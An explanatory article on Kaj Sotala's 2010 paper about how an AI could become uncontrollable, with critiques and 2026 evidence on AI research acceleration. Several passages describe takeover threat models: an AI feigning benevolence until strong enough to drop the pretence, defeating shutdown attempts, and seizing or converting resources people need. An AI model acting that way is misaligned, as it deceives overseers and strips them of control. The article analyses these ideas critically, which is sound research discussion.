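# Kaj Sotala's 2010 paper "From Mostly Harmless to Civilization-Threatening" and how its argument developed

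## The paper and the debate it entered in 2010

*From Mostly Harmless to Civilization-Threatening* (2010) is a paper by Kaj Sotala about how an artificial intelligence (AI) might become too powerful for people to control. Sotala asked how an AI could become superintelligent and how much that should worry people. He wrote the paper as a visiting fellow of the Singularity Institute, a research organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and presented it at the eighth European Conference on Computing and Philosophy in Munich in October 2010. It is about five pages long, excluding references.

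An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can work and learn across a wide range of domains, including ones its designers did not anticipate. Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) note in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* that some writers apply the term only to engineered machines, excluding brain emulations. These are hypothetical programs that reproduce a particular human brain in working detail. Sotala mainly discusses engineered AGI, though the abstract adds that emulations could take several of the same routes to power.

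Sotala starts by defining a superintelligence as a general intelligence vastly greater than that of humans, "and therefore disproportionately powerful". Much depends on whether such power does follow from intelligence. Earlier writers had often left open how a machine would acquire either one, and Sotala set out to fill in the details.

Klaus Mainzer edited the conference proceedings, which the Munich publisher Dr. Hut brought out in 2010. MIRI hosts a copy of the paper with "minor changes" from the printed text, according to a note under the citation, which doesn't list them. The subtitle differs between sources, though the argument concerns general intelligence in either case. It is "Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligences" in MIRI's copy and in *Academic Papers*, Sotala's personal list of publications. *AI risk bibliography (draft)*, a reading list from 2012, has "artificial general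 intelligences" instead, but it cites the conference presentation rather than the book, so the title may have changed between the two.

Most discussion of superintelligence at the time took place outside universities, in popular books, on internet forums and at workshops that the institute ran, but the Munich conference offered an academic audience. *ECAP10* (2010), a catalogue record of the proceedings, lists sessions on information ethics, robot ethics and the "technological singularity", a supposed point at which machines more intelligent than people transform human affairs. The computer scientist Amnon Eden sent out the call for papers on the singularity. Shulman shared it in *Singularity Call For Papers* with readers of LessWrong, a forum close to the institute, offered to help with drafts and said the institute might pay for travel. Shulman wrote that the papers could help or harm the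 field's legitimacy, depending on their quality. Eden (2010) asked participants, among other things, what the empirical content of the singularity hypothesis was and whether anyone could refute it.

The institute was small. In its overview, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) acknowledged that it could not carry out all the research it thought necessary and hoped to seed the work elsewhere, partly through visiting fellows. It relied on donors, and in December MIRI (2010) thanked Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, and Edwin Evans, who ran a mobile software company, for backing a fundraising drive. The institute's main proposal was "Friendly AI", meaning AI whose benevolent motives stay the same as it rewrites its own code.

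### What others had already argued

The oldest piece of the argument is from 1965, when I. J. Good suggested that a machine able to raise its own intelligence would keep finding more to improve and would soon be far more intelligent than people. Good called this an intelligence explosion. Vernor Vinge brought the idea to a wide audience in 1993, calling it the singularity and saying he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge (2010) stood by that forecast in *The Technological Singularity*. In 1998, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.

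Two works from 2008 matter more for Sotala's paper. One is a chapter on AI as a factor in global risk by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher. Sotala takes from it the comparison of self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each gain in reasoning ability sets off further gains and the process may or may not "go critical". Sotala also credits Yudkowsky with the view that building safe AI requires firm theoretical grounding.

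The other work is Stephen Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives", which explains why a machine with a harmless-looking goal might still do harm. A machine whose only goal is to compute digits of pi could compute more of them with more computers, which need electricity, metal and land. The goal sets no stopping point and gives the machine no reason to leave any of these resources to people. The same holds if the goal is proving theorems or making paperclips, so the conclusion doesn't depend on guessing the machine's goal. Yudkowsky and colleagues attribute the danger to indifference rather than malice, since human survival takes scarce resources and an AI may have other uses for them. They add that such a machine might pretend to be benevolent until it was strong enough to stop pretending, because people would destroy it if it showed its aims too early.

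A sceptic could reject the argument's assumption that the machine pursues its goal without limit. A machine whose goal was to compute only a thousand digits of pi would have much less reason to take over a power station. Yudkowsky and colleagues, citing Omohundro, say that many AIs will converge toward maximising some goal, and give the example of AIs that evolve under selection for reproduction. That is a reason to expect some maximisers, but it hardly shows that every AI would be one.

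### Capability and motive

Sotala's paper joins a claim about what an AI could do to a claim about what it would want. Written out in steps, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. An AI could gain large advantages over people.
2. With enough of them, it would be close to impossible to control.
3. Almost any goal would give it a reason to take resources that people need.
4. So an AI that nobody can control might take them, without any hostility to people.

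Nearly the whole paper is about the advantages a machine could have over humans, which Sotala sorts into hardware, self-improvement and mental architecture, other benefits of being software, and human handicaps. Sotala includes some advantages that have little to do with intelligence in the ordinary sense. A greater-than-human intelligence is a concern because people would find it hard to anticipate and control, and a machine of ordinary intelligence could be hard to control for other reasons.

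Sotala's paper discusses motive in only a few sentences of its conclusion, which rely on Omohundro and Yudkowsky. That is a fair way to use five pages, but the argument depends on a machine's motives as well as its advantages. A machine with every advantage on the list would not be much of a threat if it had a stable desire to help people, and somebody could unplug one that wanted the world's electricity but was no faster or better than a person. The paper offers nothing to persuade readers who doubt Omohundro's reasoning.

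The argument that these advantages would make an AI uncontrollable is weaker than it first looks. Sotala mentions that an AI might buy hardware or get computing power illegally, and that it might learn to model people better than they could model it. But the paper does not explain how an AI would use these abilities to defeat an attempt to shut it down, and thinking fast would not be enough by itself. Sotala's later work on scenarios covered this in much more detail.

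In the abstract, Sotala also promises to estimate how worried people should be, but never really gives an estimate. The paper concludes that an AI *can* become nearly impossible to control and that caution is warranted, but it gives no probability for either half of the argument or for the two together.

In the same volume, Fox and Shulman (2010) addressed machines' motives in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*. They considered three ways in which greater intelligence might make a machine kinder: kindness might benefit the machine, a benevolent disposition might endure as the machine grew, or the machine might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They argued that none of these is dependable unless designers deliberately arrange for it. Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, reports a presentation by Fox on the same thesis. Fox argued that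 kindness benefits an agent because others can monitor, punish and reward it, and that people may be unable to do that to a superintelligence.

The two papers' arguments depend on each other more than their titles suggest. If Sotala is right about control, fear of punishment would give a powerful AI no reason to behave well; otherwise, a selfish AI might cooperate for as long as people could make it worthwhile.

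### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

On 29 October, three weeks after the conference, Ben Goertzel (2010) publicly attacked the institute's position in a blog post titled *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. Goertzel had held the title of director of research at the institute, which in 2008 had helped to fund OpenCog, the AGI system he was building. He disputed the belief that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. Commenters who held that belief had been telling him to give up OpenCog.

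The post does not mention Sotala's paper, and the paper was not a reply to the post. Sotala was still collecting figures for the paper on 10 August, according to its reference list, and had presented it by 6 October. They are still worth comparing because Goertzel complained that he had never seen a clear logical argument for the Scary Idea and had to reconstruct one. His reconstruction has four premises, and Sotala's paper is much more relevant to some than to others. A "hard takeoff" here means a rise to dominance too fast for people to respond to.

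| Premise in the reconstruction | Goertzel's view | What Sotala offers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A mind drawn at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans | Fairly plausible, though great intelligence might bring empathy with it | No odds; a borrowed argument that an AI may need our resources |
| Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon lose all respect for them | Doubtful; values have always changed and seem fairly robust | Nothing |
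| Past a certain level of intelligence a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people would have little hope of stopping it | Possible, with unknown odds, and very unlikely before an AI has plainly matched a highly intelligent human | Most of the paper, though Sotala leaves open whether self-improvement would run away |
| A hard takeoff from a design without a safety proof would very probably go badly for humans | No strong view | A mention of Yudkowsky's call for firm theory |

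Goertzel's most general complaint was that showing something scary is possible is very different from showing it is likely. This applies to Sotala's paper, which is almost entirely about what an AI could do, but the paper's conclusion is correspondingly mild. Goertzel agreed that AGI carries significant risks and might in the worst case wipe out humanity, and could probably have accepted that "caution is warranted". Goertzel rejected the much stronger claim, which Sotala's five-page paper does not establish.

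Goertzel and Sotala disagree more sharply, at least by implication, about what to do next. Goertzel doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe, because a proof holds only under assumptions about physics that may later change, and because nobody knows how to turn an everyday notion like "safety" into a precise mathematical goal. He thought it better to build early systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, study their ethics by experiment, and then decide whether to go on, pause, or build something to keep watch over the technology. That plan works only if the early systems stay manageable while people study them, and Sotala lists reasons why they might not. But Sotala also concedes that the first AIs might have worse limitations than people and need much time and effort to improve, which is close to the gradual path Goertzel expected.

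Commenters on LessWrong raised rougher objections to the motive claim. In the thread on Goertzel's post, *Ben Goertzel* (2010), one argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would cooperate with people, since wiping them out would give up endless mutually profitable exchanges for a one-off gain. Another cited comparative advantage, the economic principle that a party better at everything can still gain by trading with a weaker one, because it cannot do everything at once.

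The replies accepted that trading with a weaker partner beats ignoring it, but argued that an AI might have a further option, which is to take the partner apart and use the material. Suppose a person produces one unit a day of something the AI wants, and the matter and energy that keep the person alive would produce fifty if the AI rebuilt them as machinery. The AI would then gain more from conversion than from trade. Dealing with slow-thinking humans might also use more resources than the trade brought in. This reasoning seems right as far as it goes, but it assumes that the AI can do the converting and that nobody can penalize it for doing so, so the argument again depends on the AI's capability.

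On 1 November, a few days after Goertzel's post, another LessWrong post, *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, asked the institute (SIAI) to set out its case properly. It requested a decision procedure with subjective probabilities and the reasoning behind them, so that outsiders could put in their own values and see the result. The document was to cover, among other things, how AI compared with other threats to humanity, the downsides of slowing AI research, how likely gradual development was compared with an intelligence explosion, and whether superhuman intelligence would be dangerous without an enabling technology such as advanced nanotechnology. When a commenter recommended the institute's new overview, the poster replied that it was only a very basic introduction.

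Sotala's paper would have met little of this request. It discusses how fast an AI might outstrip people and what intelligence and copying could do without nanotechnology, but it has no decision procedure and no comparison with other risks. In the comments, Goertzel predicted that a formal version would yield a spread of probabilities too broad to justify confidence in either doom or safety. Another commenter thought the numbers would be order-of-magnitude guesses that would mostly give opponents something to attack.

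Commenters in the same thread also disagreed about what small probabilities imply. One argued that if starting an AI carries a 0.1% chance of killing everyone, then with 6.5 billion people alive, starting it is morally equal to killing 6.5 million. Another replied that if the same AI also has a 0.2% chance of saving everyone, starting it saves a net 6.5 million lives in expectation, and refusing to start it becomes the crime. A third pointed out that this no longer follows if more work beforehand could improve the odds.

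The discussion of speed was more substantial. One commenter held that the claim of an intelligence explosion amounts to a claim that AGI is hardest at the start and gets much easier later. Others objected that first prototypes of inventions usually accomplish little and may precede any large effect by decades. AI might be an exception, though. If the prototype can do the work of a brilliant researcher, the remaining problems may be as hard as ever and still be solved quickly, because many more researchers will be available. How many depends on how much computing power each one needs and how much is available when the first one works.

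## The hardware argument and its numbers

Sotala begins with speed, arguing that an AI on a machine with more processing power might think faster than a person. That would matter most in a crisis, when outcomes can depend on a quick decision, but it would also help with planning and scientific discovery. A brain runs at a fixed rate, as Salamon (2011) noted for the Singularity Institute, but a program can move to faster hardware when it becomes available. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, points out that a mind running just 10% faster than its rivals gains more than a month of extra thinking every year.

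In the 2010 paper, Sotala suggests a far bigger lead. A brain emulation that reproduced the biology in detail would need between 10^18 and 10^25 floating-point operations per second (FLOPS), a measure of how fast a computer does arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part. Sotala takes this range from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, along with a forecast that this much computing power would cost $1 million sometime between 2019 and 2044. But Sotala estimates that the brain carries out only about 10^11 operations per second (OPS), so an emulation seems wasteful. Researchers could study an emulation, work out its principles and write a much more efficient program that could run on the same computer. Such a program might do twenty-five years of thinking in about eight seconds.

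Sotala mentions only the earlier, more optimistic of the roadmap's two date ranges. Grace (2015), writing for the forecasting project AI Impacts, gives these as 2019 to 2044 if prices follow the trend for supercomputers, and 2042 to 2087 if they follow the trend for ordinary computers. Sandberg himself was cautious about emulation a few years later. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, found a significant chance of emulation before 2064, provided that it is feasible at all.

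Sotala adds, citing the physicist Seth Lloyd, that physics would allow computers of about 10^40 OPS. The 2012 paper gives this as the limit for one kilogram of ordinary matter in a one-litre box, and says that exotic matter which exploded during the calculation could reach 10^50. The higher limit comes from treating the computer's whole mass as usable energy. *Molecular Electronics*, a review of the physics, gives the formula as 4mc²/h, where h is Planck's constant. For a kilogram, the result is 5.4 × 10^50. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd warns that there is no guarantee anyone will ever reach such limits. They are a good reason to doubt that the brain is near the best possible computer, but they don't help predict how much computing power $1 million will buy in 2044.

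### Checking the eight seconds

Twenty-five years is about 7.9 × 10^8 seconds, so fitting it into eight seconds takes a speedup of 10^8. The printed figures give a speedup of only 10^7 (10^18 divided by 10^11), which would fit the twenty-five years into 79 seconds. Eight seconds would require 10^19 FLOPS.

That slip makes little difference, since 79 seconds is still alarming. A more important discrepancy is that the figure for the brain is a thousand times lower than the one in the source Sotala cites.

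Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the brain's computing power from the retina's. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point in an image. The retina makes a million such detections ten times a second, so matching it takes 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. Moravec's earlier estimate, recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, was 10^13, which is also higher than 10^11.

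A footnote in the 2012 paper probably explains the difference. There is no reliable way to convert instructions into floating-point operations, so Sotala used a rough rule from the roadmap, that FLOPS grow as MIPS to the power of 0.8. Under this rule, 10^14 becomes 10^11.2, and Bostrom's original figure of 10^17 OPS becomes 10^13.6. The 2012 paper credits Bostrom with an estimate of 10^14 FLOPS, so both results match its figures after rounding.

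The conversion is wrong because the rule relates *millions* of instructions to *millions* of floating-point operations, and with an exponent other than one, changing the units changes the answer. The mistake was easy to make because, as Grace noticed, the roadmap's text gives FLOPS where its graph shows millions of FLOPS. Using the roadmap's fitted formula, MFLOPS = 2.3 × MIPS^0.89, Grace converted Moravec's estimate to about 3 × 10^13 FLOPS. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, dropped the conversion and gave the original figures, 10^14 OPS for Moravec and 10^17 for Bostrom.

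The effect on the claim is large. The table ignores the difference between OPS and FLOPS except in the row that uses Grace's conversion.

| Computer (FLOPS) | Needed for one mind at human speed | Speedup | Time for 25 years of thought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^18 | 10^11 (as printed in 2010) | 10^7 | 79 seconds |
| 10^19 | 10^11 | 10^8 | 8 seconds |
| 10^18 | 3 × 10^13 (Moravec, converted by Grace) | 33,000 | 6.6 hours |
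| 10^18 | 10^14 (Moravec) | 10^4 | 22 hours |
| 10^18 | 10^17 (Bostrom) | 10 | 2.5 years |
| 10^22 | 10^14 (Moravec) | 10^8 | 8 seconds |

Eight seconds is still possible with Moravec's real figure if the computer was built for a more detailed emulation at 10^22 FLOPS. With Bostrom's estimate and the smallest emulation, the AI is only ten times as fast as a person. The argument still holds after the correction, but the range is too wide to put much trust in any single number from it.

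Moravec's estimate also assumes a very efficient program that imitates what groups of a thousand neurons do together. The estimate allows each neuron about 1,000 instructions per second, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate a real one. That fits Sotala's idea of abstracting away the biology, but it means the speedup is the difference between a brute-force program and an excellent one that nobody knows how to write. The first working AI might need far more computing power than the excellent program.

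### More processors or faster ones

Sotala raises an objection to all this. Computers have been gaining power mainly by adding processors that work side by side, and this does little for a task in which each step needs the result of the one before. Amdahl's law gives the size of the problem. If a fraction f of a program's running time can be spread over n processors, the speedup is

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

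If the speedup is 10^4, as in the table, one brain's worth of computing counts as one processor, and 99% of thinking can be spread across processors, the formula gives 1/(0.01 + 0.000099), or about 99. Twenty-five years of thought would then take three months, instead of the 22 hours it would take at the full speedup. Adding more processors would barely help, because the remaining 1% caps the speedup at 100. To get even half of the full 10^4, the AI would have to spread 99.99% of its thinking across processors.

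Sotala's reply comes from the computer scientist John Gustafson, who observed in 1988 that people use bigger computers to work on bigger problems. The part of the work that can be split among processors grows with the data, while the serial part stays about the same. If serial steps take 1% of the running time on the large machine, ten thousand processors do about 9,900 times as much work as one processor would in the same time.

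This is right, but it changes the claim. A machine that considers 9,900 times as much evidence before a decision may decide better but no sooner, and Sotala had started from the value of quick decisions in a crisis. Sotala more or less concedes this in the 2012 paper, suggesting that extra parallel power might act like a larger working memory, letting a mind follow more trains of thought and take more into account.

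The 2010 paper also infers from the brain's parallel structure that general intelligence "does parallelize well". The brain shows that many slow parts can together think at human speed, but not that adding parts makes thought faster. A better reply would be that neurons are slow. Moravec says a neuron can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses per second, so a second of thought probably contains at most a few thousand sequential neural steps, while a modern chip goes through billions. A machine laid out like a brain could therefore run much faster than one, if it could move signals between its processors quickly enough.

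Sotala's remaining evidence comes from people. Their performance in many domains correlates with a general intelligence factor, *g*, which correlates with brain size. The 2012 paper adds similar correlations among rats and across species. If bigger brains are more intelligent, an AI with more hardware might be too.

This is weak support for such a large extrapolation. Human brains differ in size by far less than a factor of ten, and the argument concerns factors of ten thousand or more. A correlation between brain size and intelligence among people also can't establish that adding tissue to a brain would make it more intelligent, since health or genes might affect both. Sotala also cites research suggesting that people with higher *g* use *less* of their brain's resources on a given task, which could just as well mean that good organisation matters more than quantity. The comparison across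 species covers a wider range of sizes, but species also differ in many other ways.

The evidence on what extra computing power does for machines is better, though people disagree about how to interpret it. One *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the intelligence explosion, reports that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess, Go and protein folding. However, whether a gain is linear depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so each equal step up in rating multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor.

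### Whether the hardware comes early or late

Sotala's broader claim is that the more hardware improves before anyone creates a digital intelligence, the larger that intelligence's initial advantage will be. This is usually called a hardware overhang, meaning that far more computing power is available than a newly invented AI program needs.

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010), a paper from the same conference, examined when an overhang should occur. It began with a popular argument that cheap hardware will lead to human-level AI within a couple of decades. The day after he and Shulman gave their talk, Sandberg wrote in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), that the link between hardware and AI performance was real but fairly weak in many domains. Computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in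 computer science twentyfold, without a comparable improvement in machine intelligence. Progress might depend on rare ideas that must come one after another, in which case 10,000 researchers working for a year would probably not beat 1,000 working for ten.

They conclude that if hardware is the main obstacle, the first human-level AI will arrive early, on about the largest computer its makers can afford. It will have little spare capacity for extra speed or copies, and the pace of new hardware will at first limit growth. If software is the main obstacle, they expect hardware to keep improving past the necessary level, so the AI will arrive late, with a large hardware overhang and a sudden takeoff. Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for a singularity that was both late and smooth.

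This makes Sotala's claim conditional. The eight-second scenario applies only if software is the bottleneck, since the big computer must exist before the efficient program does. Sandberg considered this late case the dangerous one, because most societies would be unprepared and the leading developers would have reasons to cut corners on safety. He mentioned deliberately slowing chip improvement as a possible precaution, but asked who would want to do that.

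### The speed explosion

In 2012 Sotala added a scenario in which digital researchers design a faster computer, move onto it, and so finish the next design sooner. If they need eighteen months to double their speed, the next doubling takes nine months and the one after that four and a half, so an infinite series of doublings would take only three years. In practice some physical limit would stop the process.

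Manufacturing would slow the speed explosion well before then. If each generation of chips also takes six months to build, a doubling can't take less than six months, however fast the thinking is. Growth would still be very rapid, but the doubling times would stop shrinking. Sotala and Yampolskiy accept that a rapid speed explosion requires automating much of hardware manufacturing, and suggest that this may have happened by the time AGI exists.

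They also apply Amdahl's reasoning to research. Halving the human share of the work at most doubles the pace, but they say that cutting it from 50% to 1% could make development "ninety-nine times faster". By Amdahl's law, that second cut speeds up development by at most a factor of fifty, and a factor of a hundred requires going from fully human research to 1%. Their point holds with the smaller number, since most of the acceleration still comes as the human share approaches zero.

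According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, Thorstad makes the more basic objection that the design effort behind the steady improvement in chips kept growing, whereas Bostrom had assumed it was constant. The need for growing effort could stop the explosion altogether. If each doubling of speed takes twice as much design work as the last, researchers who think twice as fast only keep pace, and every generation still takes eighteen months. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a way to avoid relying on chip factories, in which AI systems improve their software and run it on existing chips.

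### Has there been an overhang?

By November 2012 the fastest supercomputer had reached 10^16 FLOPS, a hundred times Moravec's estimate for the brain if one ignores the difference in units, but no AGI had appeared. Sotala and Yampolskiy inferred that an overhang might be building up, although Moravec's estimate might have been too low. In 2015 Grace calculated that enough computing to match Moravec's estimate cost about $3 an hour. Grace remarked that if Moravec was right and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution would already have begun. The cheapest emulation in the roadmap would have cost about $100,000 an hour.

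The AI systems that followed were large models trained on expensive hardware. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks computing in AI, finds that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. It estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. A brain working at Moravec's rate would need about 160,000 years to do that many. Sotala's calculation covers only running a finished mind and leaves out making one, which turned out to take an enormous amount of computing.

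Recent spending and chip shortages also seem to fit Shulman and Sandberg's hardware branch, with developers near the limit of what they can afford, much better than the overhang of 2010. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* shows the cost of the most expensive training run rising from under $1 million a decade ago to hundreds of millions now. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* traces the 2025 shortage to memory and chip packaging.

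The speeds don't match the 2010 picture either. A run the size of Grok 4's, spread over a hundred days, needs a computer that sustains about 6 × 10^19 FLOPS. By Moravec's figure of 10^14, that computer should get through twenty-five years of thought in 23 minutes. Language models write much faster than people, but nowhere near that fast. One that produced a hundred words a second would be about forty times as fast as a person talking, and would get through twenty-five years of talk in seven or eight months. The shortfall is partly the serial problem Sotala raised, because these models normally write one piece of a word at a time, each depending on what came before. Epoch AI now rates chips for running models by their memory and the communication between them as well as by FLOPS. Quality also limits the comparison. When Epoch tried six models on its own staff's work in November 2026, including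 the leading ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, none met the standard it sets for employees.

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power, and that the best-funded developers together were probably using less than half. A developer in OpenAI's position that acquired all the rest would have seven to ten times as much as before. A computer that has finished training a model can also run many copies of it. But a tenfold increase, mostly from computers already busy with other work, is far smaller than the ten-thousand-fold or ten-million-fold increase in Sotala's scenario.

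A breakthrough in software could still produce the larger surplus. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller rivals despite its record amount of training data, and that some observers suspect it lacked their algorithmic improvements. Nobody has yet written a general intelligence as efficient as Moravec supposed the brain to be. If somebody does, data centres will already have the machines to run it at great speed, and far more of them than in 2010.

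## Self-improvement, copying and human limits

Faster hardware lets a mind do more of the same thinking, but an AI might also think better. Sotala's argument for this begins with human bias, which leads people to stick with poor arrangements out of habit, invest badly, convict the innocent and fall for scams, a few of them large enough to crash a national economy. A mind without these biases would reason more reliably and could exploit them in others.

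Sotala suggests that some biases may be rules of thumb that no longer suit the modern world, while others may be shortcuts that do the best possible job with a brain's limited computing power. An AI would need spare computing power to replace a shortcut, but not to drop an outdated rule. Sotala (2012) reports that more intelligent people are less prone to overconfidence and hindsight bias, which suggests that some biases do come from limited computing power and that the bias argument therefore depends partly on the hardware argument.

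It is almost certainly possible to reason better than people do, but Sotala admitted in 2010 that the first AIs might share human biases or have worse limitations. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) found a weakness of this sort in *TasteVal*, a test of how well AI models plan research. The best human researchers measured how much their results varied by chance, and then ignored any gain smaller than that. Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it often had no good way to tell an improvement from luck.

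### When improvements feed on each other

Sotala also claims that each improvement in reasoning could set off others, in a chain that "might or might not" go critical. To illustrate, suppose each improvement leads to another one k times as large. If k is less than 1, the gains shrink and their total approaches 1/(1 − k) times the first gain, which is twice the first gain when k is 0.5 and ten times when k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit, and the result is an intelligence explosion. Sotala doesn't estimate k, which could also change as the improvements continue.

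In 2012 Sotala discussed some reasons why k might be low. Richard Loosemore had argued that it may be impossible to derive a mind's overall behaviour from the rules its parts follow, in which case an AI could not work out which changes to itself would help. Sotala replied that the AI could still use trial and error, testing altered copies of itself and deleting the failures. Another possible reason was that intelligence might be a collection of special-purpose tricks, with no compact theory like the one for gravity. Improvement would then be slow and piecemeal.

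Sotala gave an example of how much ordinary software can improve. Between 1988 and 2003, computers became 43 million times faster at solving a standard production-planning problem. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. But that was one well-defined problem, and a mind may have far less room for improvement.

Today's large neural networks are closer to Loosemore's picture than to an AI that reads its own design documents. Engineers choose the training procedure, but the training itself sets the network's billions of parameters. AI systems therefore contribute to self-improvement mostly as human researchers do, by running experiments on how to train the next model.

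In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) argues that k would fall, comparing research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. The remaining problems would be just as hard for AI researchers.

Thorstad applies this to Nick Bostrom's formula, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the design effort divided by the difficulty of further progress. If an AI does its own design work, effort rises with its intelligence. Growth is then exponential if difficulty stays constant, and reaches infinity in a finite time if difficulty falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, as Bostrom supposed. If difficulty instead rises in proportion to intelligence, it cancels the rise in effort and growth is linear. Thorstad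 finds little evidence that difficulty falls and a good deal that it rises.

The critique is a serious problem for anyone who predicts machines thousands of times more intelligent than people, but an AI could become hard to control well before that point. Thorstad accepts that research may still go "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. At k = 0.9, a chain of improvements eventually stops, but the total gain is still ten times the first.

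### Bottlenecks and feedback

Thorstad also points out that one slow step can delay everything else. In Sotala and Yampolskiy's example, cutting the human share of research from 50% to 1% gives at most a fiftyfold gain.

Experiments could make the gain much smaller. Suppose running them takes 10% of the project's original length and nothing speeds them up. The same cut in human work then shortens the project from 60% of its original length to 11%, making it only about five and a half times faster. To do better, the AI would have to run fewer experiments.

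Jaffe and Sherburn measured this ability on eight AI research tasks. A model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments on a single chip for up to 40 hours of computing. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before.

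That looks like the start of a chain reaction, but the doubling time for the quality of the models' final results stayed at 14.6 months throughout. None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature. The human experts' submissions didn't either, so this is weak evidence that the models lack something people have.

The tasks also came with quick, reliable scores, and Sotala's later work suggests why that matters. In the 2017 paper *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala considered the objection that errors pile up in any long-range prediction, as they do in weather forecasts, so extra intelligence soon stops helping, and replied that such limits are real but people may be nowhere near them. In one forecasting tournament, the best amateurs predicted events 300 days away more accurately than other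 participants predicted events 100 days away.

The paper also reviews research on how people become experts. Weather forecasters and chess masters get prompt, clear feedback and become very good, while experience helps intelligence analysts and stockbrokers, who often lack such feedback, much less. If AI learns in a similar way, it should improve fastest at research whose results can be clearly scored and more slowly at choosing what to study.

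In the abstract of an early draft, Sotala called it plausible that AI systems could become dominant in "mere days or weeks". He left this out of the abstract of a later manuscript, though in the text he still declined to rule out rapid development.

The results from 2026 fit the feedback argument fairly well. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by roughly half, although four tasks are too few to be sure. Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI research proposals with what researchers later published. The models matched the broad directions of that research but did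 far worse at matching its concrete approaches.

TASTE, a benchmark that Baig, Joren and Benton built and Anthropic published, tests how well models predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. With only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from chance.

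Even so, AI may already be speeding up its own development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises an assessment of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3), and that research done by AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, answers no, based on early evidence. Both can be right, because research can go twice as fast while people still do much of it.

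Another sign comes from pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text before the later training that turns it into an assistant (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

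A chain reaction is only one possible cause of the acceleration. On LessWrong, the pseudonymous gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of human research at once. A single new technique can also speed up progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) attributes an acceleration on three of four measures to reasoning models. The curve should flatten once a backlog of research is used up, whereas a self-sustaining loop should keep making it steeper. There is less than a year of data since the acceleration began, which is too little to tell which is happening.

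### A society of copies

An AI could multiply without becoming more intelligent. Raising and training a human worker takes decades, but a program can run on as many machines as are available. Sotala suggests picturing a society of agents "working in perfect coordination" rather than a lone genius against humanity.

The copies might earn enough to pay for their own hardware. The economist Robin Hanson argued that employers would keep copying the cheapest capable worker until wages fell to the cost of the hardware. AI labor is already cheaper than human labor in some cases. In TasteVal, an average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert.

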